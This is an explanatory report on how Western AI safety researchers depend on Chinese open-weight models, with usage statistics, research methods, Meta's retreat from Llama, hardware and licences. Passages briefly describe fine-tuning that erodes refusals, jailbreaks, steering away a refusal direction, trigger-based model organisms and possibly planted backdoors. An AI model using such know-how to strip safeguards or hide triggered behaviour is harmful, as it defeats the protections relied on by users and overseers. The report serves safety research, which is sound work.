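# Western AI safety research and its reliance on Chinese open-weight models

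## What open-weight models are and why safety researchers need them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The term usually refers to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT itself runs on closed models. OpenAI keeps their parameters on its own servers, and people use the models through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get text back.

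AI safety researchers study how AI systems come to deceive people, help with harmful acts or pursue goals their developers did not intend, and how to detect and prevent this. Staff at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can examine the inner workings of their own models. Researchers at universities, non-profits and small independent groups mostly cannot, so they work on open-weight models. For some years the obvious choice was an American model, especially one of Meta's Llama models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A good part of Western safety research now depends on what a few Chinese companies choose to publish.

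### From raw text to an assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers used in this computation, and training adjusts them little by little to improve the output.

Developers train language models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives and may answer a question with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both phases for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. The model processed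 about 5.5 trillion tokens of text in the main stage of pretraining. In post-training it first imitated example answers, then learned to favour the better of two answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which answers earn a reward, in many cases for passing an automatic check. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training nine on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips. The team puts the cost at $2.75 million, excluding earlier experiments. Few university groups can spend that much on one model, so most start from somebody else's weights.

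Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer trains the model on harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, paired with answers that decline, until the model also declines similar requests outside the training set. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It can add a skill, but it can also erode the effects of earlier training, including refusals.

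Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Hangzhou startup DeepSeek used the outputs of R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A distilled model can therefore have two origins. Meta, an American company, pretrained the Llama versions, which then learned their way of reasoning from a Chinese company's model.

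Reasoning models such as R1 write out a chain of thought, their step-by-step working, before the final answer. Safety researchers read it for signs of what drives the answer and test whether it is a faithful account. Closed developers often obscure it, which also makes their models harder to distil, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. With an open-weight reasoning model, researchers can read the whole chain, rewrite it halfway through and let the model continue from the altered version.

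### Open-weight and fully open

Most open-weight releases include the weights, code to run the model and a technical report, but not the training data or training code. Fully open models include those too, along with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and their own Olmo as fully open families. Companies and journalists call almost any downloadable model "open source", whether or not it is fully open. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state media outlet, acknowledges in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights.

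The questions researchers can study depend on what developers release. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examines the order in which skills appear during pretraining. It needed about twenty checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, so it used Olmo, LLM360 and Pythia, three families with such checkpoints publicly available. It included no Qwen or DeepSeek models. Alibaba did not release even a base version of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, so outsiders cannot compare that model before and after post-training.

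Undisclosed training data can also spoil an experiment that isn't about pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, where rewards unrelated to correct answers may raise the score as much as proper rewards do if the training data already contained the test questions. An experimenter who cannot search the data cannot rule this out.

In November 2026, Ai2 published five small base models for researchers with little hardware. The models have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and come with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight chips, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. Models this small are useful for studying how learning proceeds, but they are far less capable than the systems that worry safety researchers most.

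### Methods that need the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels of access for outside auditors. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and observes outputs. White-box access adds the weights and everything computed from them. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access, and a fully open release adds much of the outside-the-box material.

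Much of the value of white-box access comes from the model's activations. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand, called an activation vector. A chat interface returns only the final text, but anyone who holds the weights can record the activation vector *h* at any layer or change it while the model is running. Four common safety research methods depend on this or on being able to retrain the model freely.

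A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, a researcher collects *h* from passages in which the model is honest and passages in which it is lying, then fits a vector *w* and a number *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), a value between 0 and 1, separates the two sets. If the probe also works on new passages, the activations contain information about honesty in an easily readable form, but the model may not use that information.

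Sparse autoencoders address the problem that a single number in *h* rarely represents one thing. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that approximates *h* as a sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where the *d* are many thousands of learned directions and nearly all the coefficients *f* are zero for any given token. It is trained to reconstruct *h* accurately while keeping the active coefficients few or small. Researchers then collect the texts on which a direction is active and try to name what it represents, such as a language, a city or an apologetic tone. These names are interpretations, and some directions have no clear one.

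Researchers can use a steering vector to change a model's activations while it runs. They might average the activations for a set of harmful requests and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones to get a vector *v*. They then replace the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. If adding *v* makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing *v* makes it comply with harmful ones, the direction plays a causal part in refusal, which a probe alone could not establish.

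A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. The fault might be a concealed goal, or a tendency to write insecure code only when the prompt mentions a certain year. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check whether a detection method finds it. Some developers of closed models sell limited fine-tuning, which is sometimes enough to create a model organism. But researchers need the weights to examine its internals or give it to another laboratory for independent testing.

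### What published research does with weights

In October 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, published *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), which measured how researchers use open and closed models. Miller et al. chose eight open-weight families, took up to 100 of the most cited papers that mention each one in the title or abstract, and identified work that could not have been done through an API. Of roughly 550 papers, 258 described work that required the weights, or 242 after removing duplicates. They also examined 137 papers that used closed models, nearly all of them GPT-4 or Claude 3, for comparison.

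They found eight kinds of use. Five are possible only with weights: continuing pretraining on large new bodies of text, compressing models, combining several models, testing how models run on particular hardware, and a mixed category of other modifications. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals mostly require weights too, because closed developers offer such restricted access. The eighth use, prompting, works on any model. Of the 258 papers, 67% involved fine-tuning and 27% examined internals. Of the 137 closed-model papers, 129 only used prompting, and the other eight fine-tuned models through OpenAI's API.

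That API, which Miller and colleagues used as their standard for comparison, accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data without special permission, offered a few settings, and reported three measures of progress. OpenAI had halved the data limit during the study. Researchers who depend on closed models also cannot repeat an experiment once the company withdraws the version they used. Governments can cut off access too. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline.

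Several papers in the sample are safety research in the strict sense. A group in Singapore located a few layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that matter most for refusing harmful requests, and edited them to strengthen the defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusal training. Another group used white-box access to design images that controlled a model's output in over 80% of attempts. But the study also includes an experiment that did not need open weights. Researchers used OpenAI's API to fine-tune the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of hostile examples, which degraded its refusals. Fine-tuning it on some 50,000 harmless examples also weakened them.

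Closed models have the large advantage of being more capable. In late 2026 the leading public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Researchers who want to know how the most capable systems behave have to test those systems, despite the limits on access.

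CSET selected papers by model name, so 258 out of 550 is not an estimate of how much research in general needs weights. The study is good evidence of what researchers use weights for, but not of whose weights they use today. Its papers date from 2019 to 2024, and the newest model family in the sample came out in April 2024, before Qwen took the lead. Only 17 of the 258 entries concern Qwen models, and CSET had to relax its selection rules to include the family at all.

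### The developers

Ten developers come up often in work on open-weight models. The four Chinese ones in the table are a selection, since Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* lists Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab as newer US startups backed by the chip maker Nvidia. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters (B). CSET notes that most models in its sample had 7B to 70B, which one graphics chip or a small group of them can handle, so a family's smaller models often matter more to a university laboratory than its flagship.

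| Developer | Country | Family | Examples of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Qwen3 (April 2025), eight models from 0.6B to 235B |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025), 671B, and distilled models of 1.5B to 70B |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | K2 (July 2025), 1,000B; K3.1 Pro (2026) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | China | GLM | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), 106B and 355B |
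| Meta | United States | Llama | Llama 2 (July 2023), 7B to 70B; Llama 3 (April 2024) |
| Google | United States | Gemma | Gemma 3 (2025), up to 27B |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b (2025) |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | Several models, including new ones in 2026 for companies' own servers |
| Ai2 | United States | Olmo | Olmo 3 (2025), 7B and 32B, fully open |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (2025) |

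Alibaba's range is much wider than one row can show. The company says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, according to *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### How a model's origin could matter

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model inherits decisions its developer made in private about which texts to train on, which requests to refuse and which answers to prefer. This is as true of Llama as of Qwen. A model's Chinese origin could also matter to research in four ways.

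One problem is political censorship. Chinese developers train their models to refuse, evade or answer falsely on topics sensitive to the Chinese government, and that training could affect experiments on honesty or refusal that have no political content. Another problem is weak refusal training. If a developer has put little effort into refusals, a jailbreak's high success rate may reflect that more than the strength of the attack. Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could have planted a backdoor that has no effect until a trigger appears in the input, and no existing method can determine everything a model will do from its weights.

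Finally, the supply of new Chinese open models is uncertain. Meinhardt and colleagues write that continued support from the Chinese government is "by no means guaranteed". Zhipu has reportedly already delayed releases because of a chip shortage, and according to Stanford HAI, the US administration is considering closer scrutiny of Chinese open models. If the supply ended, researchers could still use the copies they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the systems whose safety is in question.

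## How much research runs on Chinese models

In the first half of 2026, about 48% of the scientific papers that used language models in their research used Qwen, 30% used Llama and 18% used DeepSeek. These shares combine two counts from Dunivin's *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which searched the full text of 21 million articles and found 157,446 papers since January 2023 that used language models. The 48% includes papers by Chinese authors and papers that use Qwen only as one of many models in a comparison, so it overstates how far Western research depends on Qwen.

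### Telling use from mention

The articles come from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, a collection of machine-readable papers from all disciplines, which Dunivin downloaded in July 2026. A program searched them for 159 model names, grouped into 98 families, and found at least one name in 339,787 papers. Many of these matches were false. SOLAR, for example, is a language model, but in most papers the word refers to solar energy. Other papers name Llama or Qwen only to describe somebody else's experiment.

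Dunivin filtered the hits with three classifiers. The first used the surrounding text to determine whether an ambiguous family name referred to the language model, which left 220,844 papers. The second determined whether the authors had trained, fine-tuned, tested or queried the model, which left 178,531. The third removed passages that resembled disclosure statements, in which authors typically declare that ChatGPT helped with their manuscript. That left 167,451 papers, 157,446 of them dated between January 2023 and June 2026.

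All three classifiers are versions of SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific text. For the two that judged identity and use, Dunivin labelled 150 passages by hand per task, checked that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly agreed with those labels, and had it label 1,500 passages per task as training material. The program hid the name of the model being judged so that SciBERT could not simply learn that famous models are more likely to be in use.

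The classifier that judges whether a passage describes using a model matched DeepSeek's labels on 89% of passages it had not seen. A single passage classified as use adds that model family to the paper's record, so a paper that discusses Llama ten times without running it has ten chances to be wrongly recorded as using it. This probably inflates the number of model families per paper somewhat.

### One family or several

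Dunivin separated the 63,172 papers that used a single model family from the 94,274 that used two or more. Papers in the first group usually use a model as a tool for a task, and their results depend on the choice of model. Papers in the second group more often compare models or study AI itself, and their share of the total rose from 45% in 2023 to 64% in 2026.

The table shows the share of papers from January to June 2026 that used each of the main open-weight families. The last column combines Dunivin's counts for 16,125 papers that used one family and 29,000 that used several.

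| Family | Developer's country | One-family papers | Papers with several families | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | China | 22.0% | 62.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama | United States | 8.6% | 41.3% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek | China | 3.0% | 26.2% | 17.9% |
| Gemma | United States | 1.9% | 14.6% | 10.1% |
| Mistral | France | 0.8% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| gpt-oss | United States | 0.7% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Kimi | China | 0.1% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

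OpenAI's GPT family still leads, with 44.2% of one-family papers and 64.6% of papers with several families, but its share of one-family papers has fallen from 80.9% in 2023. Llama's share has also fallen, from peaks of 58.7% of papers with several families in 2024 and 12.0% of one-family papers in 2025.

The 62.1% for Qwen is weaker evidence of reliance than the 22.0%. Papers that used several model families used 3.5 on average, and Qwen accounted for 17.6% of those uses. If Qwen became unavailable, a study that also tested Llama and Gemma would lose one of its comparisons, while a study that used only Qwen would have to be redone with another model.

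In 2026, 44.0% of papers that used only one model family used an open-weight one. Of those, 60.5% used a Chinese family, mostly Qwen. About 27% of all one-family papers therefore used a Chinese open-weight model.

### Authors outside China

The 60.5% includes work by researchers in China. To separate it, Dunivin looked up the institutions of each paper's first and last authors and classified their names. Of the 48,129 one-family papers with country data, 28.9% had a first or last author at a Chinese institution. Another 11.5% had a first or last author with a Chinese name but no recorded Chinese institution. The remaining 59.6% had no observed link to China.

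A raw comparison of these groups would be misleading, because their papers come from different fields and dates. Dunivin therefore fitted a statistical model with three possible outcomes for each paper: a closed family, a Chinese open-weight family or another open-weight family. For each open-weight outcome *k*, the model has the form

log [P(*k*) / P(closed)] = α + *β*·*x* + *f*(*t*) + γ

where *x* records the paper's link to China, *f*(*t*) is a smooth curve for the publication date *t*, and γ is a separate adjustment for each research subfield. All the terms on the right have their own values for each *k*. Dunivin then averaged the predictions for each group over the same mix of subfields. The resulting adjusted probabilities show how the groups would differ if they worked in the same fields.

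Papers from Chinese institutions in 2026 have an adjusted probability of 37.1% of using a Chinese open-weight family, against 15.0% for all other open-weight families. For papers with no observed China link, the figures are 9.2% and 18.5%. Chinese models therefore account for about one third of open-weight choices in the unlinked group (9.2 / (9.2 + 18.5)) and 71% among papers from Chinese institutions. Papers with Chinese-named authors outside China fall between the two groups in their use of Chinese families, at 15.4%, and use other open-weight families at about the same rate as the unlinked group.

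The "no China link" group includes authors in non-Western countries such as India, Japan and Brazil. It also leaves out people with Chinese names at American and European universities, who are part of Western research. Adding them back in proportion to their numbers raises the share of Chinese models among open-weight choices outside China from 33% to about 36%.

Missing data are a more serious problem. Dunivin could establish a country for 77.1% of all one-family papers but for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026. This gap is partly due to Chinese authors, whose recent papers often lack the information. But even among 2026 papers whose authors do not have Chinese names, the country is known for 67.2% of those using open-weight models, compared with 81.4% of those using closed ones. If papers from outside China on Chinese models were only half as likely to have a recorded country as papers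 on Llama or Gemma, the true share for Chinese models would be about half rather than a third. No published figure shows how large this effect is, so one third is best treated as a low estimate.

The increase over time is much clearer. The adjusted probability that a paper with no China link used a Chinese open-weight model family was 0.3% in 2023, about a thirtieth of the 2026 figure.

### Downloads and derivative models

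*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, the American ones 723 million and the European ones 163 million. A year earlier, the Chinese models had 97 million and the American ones 177 million. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025. Qwen alone had 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, about 82% of the Chinese total, compared with 476.0 million for Llama.

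Derivative models are closer to research, since making one requires further training. Lambert and Brand counted the new ones on Hugging Face each month, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and copies that only changed the file format. Models built on Qwen rose from 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Alibaba's release of Qwen 3.5 in February 2026 may have raised that month's figure, and Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40% or more. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites a Stanford analysis in which 63% of new fine-tuned models were built on Chinese models of any kind.

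The download totals need more caution. Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files as a download, and Lambert himself calls the count "a very noisy metric" in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Developers' automated tests often fetch a small model every time they run, which can add thousands of downloads without anyone using the model for anything else. But a university may download a model once and let fifty researchers use the copy for a year. Cloud companies keep their own copies, and some users, especially in China, download from other sites such as ModelScope. The totals also combine scientists with companies and hobbyists, and do not show which country the users are in.

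Automated requests add most to the download counts of small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from their figures up to July 2025 but not from the later ones, when the gap between China and the United States grew from 23 million to 428 million. Some of that growth may consist of spikes that the earlier filter would have removed. The shift itself doesn't depend on this, because the derivative counts show it too. According to *10 chinese open weight model*, a summary by the Japanese-language blogger disktnk (2025), an earlier analysis of about 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025 also shows the shift.

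Qwen's lead is smaller in the sizes that university groups use most. As of May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the most lifetime downloads of any model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 152.4 million, compared with 133.8 million for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The ten most downloaded models of that size include four from Qwen, with 292 million downloads in total, and four from Llama, with 268 million. Lifetime totals favour older models, so they are better evidence that researchers still use Llama than that new projects choose it.

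### The Relative Adoption Metric

Because small models collect so many downloads, Lambert and Brand devised a score that compares each model only with others of similar size. The Relative Adoption Metric of a model *m*, measured *t* days after its release, is

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

where *D* is the number of downloads the model has reached by day *t*, and *C*₁₀ is the number that the tenth most downloaded model in the same size class *b* had reached by the same day after its own release. A score above 1 means that the model is on course for the top ten of its class. Lambert and Brand chose the tenth place rather than the average because one runaway success can raise a class average about tenfold.

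Two American models do very well on this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, also with about 120 billion parameters, scored 17.0 after a week and 11.0 after two months. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand followed them, but Zhipu's later GLM-5 reached 20.2 after a month, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 9.6 after three months.

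The score depends heavily on how many popular models there are of a similar size. Nemotron 3 Super had 5.2 million downloads after 60 days, fewer than Qwen 3.5 4B's 6.3 million, but it scored 11.0 against 4.1. Few developers had released popular models in Nemotron's size class, 100 to 250 billion parameters, so the tenth-placed model was easy to beat. A high score shows that a model is popular for its size, not that many researchers use it. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, appeared in only 0.7% of one-family papers in 2026 and 6.4% of the others. Dunivin expects their share to rise as publications catch up.

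Nathan Lambert, the report's lead author, runs the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models. The report grew out of data he first collected to support that campaign, and evidence of a Chinese lead helps his case. Other researchers can check much of the work because the list of tracked models is public and Hugging Face shows current download numbers. Lambert and Brand chose which models to include and left out specialised ones such as classifiers.

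### Safety and interpretability papers

Nobody appears to have published a count of Chinese model use in safety or interpretability papers alone, either in the academic literature or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the websites where much safety research is first posted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside neural networks), has no section on which models the field uses.

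The closest available counts of model use mostly cover work from before Qwen took the lead. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of research findings about AI models, tallies the models studied in papers at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, where researchers strongly preferred Llama, GPT and Mistral. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews interpretability research on syntax up to July 2025. BERT, an early Google model, accounted for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. So interpretability researchers have concentrated on one company's models before, and kept using them long after more capable ones came out.

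Dunivin's figures still allow a rough estimate. Miller and colleagues found that some kinds of safety work need model weights, and for that work only the split among open-weight models matters. If safety researchers outside China choose models as other scientists outside China do, at least a third, and perhaps as many as half, of their papers that need weights and use only one model family use a Chinese one.

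The true share could be higher, because safety researchers are mostly computer scientists who follow new releases closely, whereas only 56% of Dunivin's one-family papers are mainly about computer science. Qwen's large share of derivative models also suggests a higher figure for work that involves fine-tuning, such as making model organisms. The share could be lower in interpretability, where researchers have already built tools for particular Western models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which studies how safety behaviour and the language of a prompt become entangled inside a model, used Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The researchers had to train 60 sparse autoencoders, one for every layer of the Llama and Qwen models, but could download a finished set for Gemma.

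That study would count as a Qwen paper in Dunivin's data, although two of its three models are American. So would *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which examined the internal representations of seven models from prominent open-weight families. It used the largest model in each family's latest release that would run on a single graphics chip, and Qwen3 14B was the only Chinese one. Dunivin's method also counts a paper under Qwen if it used the model only to label data for an experiment on something else.

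## Why researchers moved from Llama to Qwen

Researchers moved from Llama to Qwen because Alibaba kept releasing models that suit small laboratories, and Meta stopped. Nathan Lambert, who works on Ai2's Olmo models, dated the change to the release of Qwen3 at the end of April 2025. "For the time being, the default is Qwen", he wrote in Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025), adding that Qwen had not clearly displaced Llama before then.

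### From Llama 3 to Muse Spark

Meta released its first Llama models in 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, they quickly became the research community's default, largely because they fit on common graphics chips. Meta released Llama 2 later that year and Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 in 2024, again in multiple sizes. In July 2024, Llama 3 still outperformed every open Chinese model. Alibaba already offered more sizes than Meta, but Llama 2's four models had about six times as many downloads as Qwen1.5's eight.

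Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, many groups began to study reinforcement learning with rewards based on automatic checks of the model's answers. Lambert writes that they did most of this work on Qwen models because those models were strong in maths and code.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, whose smallest model has 109 billion parameters. Later that month, Alibaba released Qwen3, whose models start at 0.6 billion. A group with one or two graphics cards could replace its Qwen2.5 model with a newer one of the same size or smaller, but no Llama 4 model was small enough to replace Llama 3.1 8B on the same hardware.

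A year later, on 8 April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama. Alibaba released the weights of another 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6, the same month.

### What Meta said about its retreat

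Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began to qualify the company's support for open models on 30 July 2025. He wrote in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Investors asked him about this on an earnings call the same day. He replied that his thinking had not changed much, that Meta had never released everything, and that he expected it to keep sharing leading models (Meta, 2025). But he gave two more reasons for holding some back. Some models had become too big for most other people to use, and sharing those might mainly help competitors.

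Muse Spark runs in Meta's own apps, and at launch Meta offered API access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company hopes to open-source future versions but gives no reason for withholding this one.

Some of the reasons from 2025 fit Muse Spark better than others. Meta describes the model as "small and fast by design", so size is unlikely to have been the obstacle. On safety, Meta reported in a technical post that the model was within safe margins in every category of severe risk it had measured, but it was assessing a model that ran on its own servers. Fear of helping competitors seems the most plausible of the three, but Meta has not said that this was the deciding reason.

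Zuckerberg changed course on 10 August 2026, writing in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that, now the new laboratory was up and running, Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". This suggests that the gap in releases was partly due to Meta rebuilding its AI division. He also complained that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and that this makes it harder for their open models to compete. Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer that month, about sixteen months after Llama 4.

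### Model sizes and graphics memory

To run a language model at a useful speed, a laboratory has to hold all of the model's parameters in the memory of its graphics cards. Researchers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) takes 14 gigabytes (GB). Rounding the parameters to 4 bits cuts the memory to a quarter but changes the model slightly, which can be a problem for anyone studying its activations.

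Fine-tuning takes much more memory. The standard method stores four numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself, the direction in which to adjust it, and two running averages of past adjustments. At 32 bits each, they take up 16 bytes per parameter. LoRA, a method that needs less memory, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In the table, the added parameters are assumed to amount to 1% of the model.

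| Model size | Run at 16 bits | Run at 4 bits | Fine-tune with LoRA | Fine-tune every parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 15 GB | 112 GB |
| 32B | 64 GB | 16 GB | 69 GB | 512 GB |
| 671B | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | 1,449 GB | 10,736 GB |

These are minimum figures, because the text being processed and the model's activations also take up memory. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists file sizes consistent with this arithmetic, at 16 bits about 56 GB for Qwen3.6 27B and about 470 GB for the 235B version of Qwen3.

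A laboratory with two 48 GB professional graphics cards can run a 7B or 32B model at 16 bits and fine-tune either with LoRA. Fine-tuning every parameter would take three cards for the 7B model and eleven for the 32B. DeepSeek's full R1, with 671B parameters, would need 28 cards to run at 16 bits and 224 to fine-tune in full. Even at 4 bits, its weights alone would fill seven cards.

DeepSeek's R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37B of its 671B parameters for each token. This greatly reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may need different parameters. A laboratory could pay to use R1 through an API, but it would lose access to the activations. Small groups therefore mostly study DeepSeek's reasoning through its distilled models.

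Published experiments show the same hardware limits. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, tested 22 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The researchers ran models up to 32B at 16 bits on one or two 48 GB cards, but had to reduce the 70B and 72B models to 4 bits. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a study in educational testing, reports that 70B and even 32B models were often difficult to use on the available hardware.

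That study also compares the available model sizes. The dense Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters for every token, come in 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B. Llama comes in 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B, so a researcher whose hardware can run at most a 14B model has to use the 8B Llama. Closely spaced sizes also help researchers test whether a behaviour grows or fades with scale, since the models share much of their training recipe.

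### Performance at small sizes

Qwen models also tend to do well for their size. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the 7B model beat Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on many benchmarks, and the 0.5B model beat a Gemma 2 model five times its size on several maths and coding tasks. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that each new base model roughly matches a Qwen2.5 model about twice as large, so the new 32B model performs about as well as the old 72B one. At 16 bits, its weights need 64 GB of memory, compared with 144 GB for the 72B model.

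The Qwen3 report also compares its 32B base model with American models on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Qwen3 scored 49.5%, Llama 4 Scout 40.4% and Gemma 3 27B 26.3%. Scout has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3 32B. The gaps were smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Qwen3 scored 83.6%, Scout 78.3% and Gemma the same as Scout or slightly higher.

Alibaba ran these tests itself, and a model with high scores isn't necessarily good for research. Lambert warned that Alibaba had trained the smaller Qwen3 models largely on the outputs of its larger ones, which could make them strong on benchmarks but less reliable on other tasks. Performance matters to safety researchers mainly because some behaviours require a minimum level of ability. For example, a model that can't follow a long chain of reasoning is of little use for studying whether such reasoning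 is honest.

### Licences

Alibaba released all eight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence and copyright notices. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has similar terms.

Meta and Google wrote their own terms for Llama and Gemma. The Llama 3.1 licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who publishes a model built on it to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Google's terms for Gemma 3 require anyone who passes on a modified version to bind the next user to similar restrictions. In May 2025, Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* described both families' licences as very restrictive compared with the Chinese ones.

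Qwen's licences used to be more complicated. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) lists Apache 2.0 for the 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, a research licence for the 3B version and Alibaba's own licence for the 72B version. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers in general dropped earlier limits on commercial use, which Stanford's researchers interpret as a strategy to speed up adoption.

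Licences probably mattered less to researchers than model size and performance. Llama became the default despite its licence restrictions, and a university group can usually run experiments under either model's licence. The terms matter more when the group publishes a fine-tuned model, such as a model organism, for other laboratories to test.

### Published base models

Researchers need a base model to find out what post-training changed. *Written Once, Read Differently* includes three base models, two of them from Qwen, alongside their post-trained versions. One of the Qwen models, Qwen3 4B, is especially useful because Alibaba published two assistants built on the same base, so researchers can compare how post-training changed the base in each case.

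Lambert at first praised Alibaba for releasing base versions of the whole Qwen3 family. On 4 May 2025 he corrected himself, saying that Alibaba had withheld the base weights of the two biggest models, which he identified as the 32B and the 235B. He later wrote that this had "important ramifications for research". Outsiders therefore cannot check the benchmark scores that the technical report gives for these two base models.

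The omission matters because, by Lambert's account, only these two models went through full post-training, including reinforcement learning, while Alibaba distilled the smaller ones from larger models. Researchers can compare the smaller models before and after post-training, but this mostly shows the effect of distillation. They would need the missing weights to see what Alibaba's reinforcement learning did.

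Even a published base model may have been trained on more than raw text. Lambert notes that developers often add instructions and worked reasoning towards the end of pretraining to prepare the model for post-training. In Qwen3's second pretraining stage, which used about 5 trillion tokens, Alibaba increased the share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. A behaviour that researchers find in the base model could therefore come from this stage rather than from ordinary web text.

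### Earlier results and tools

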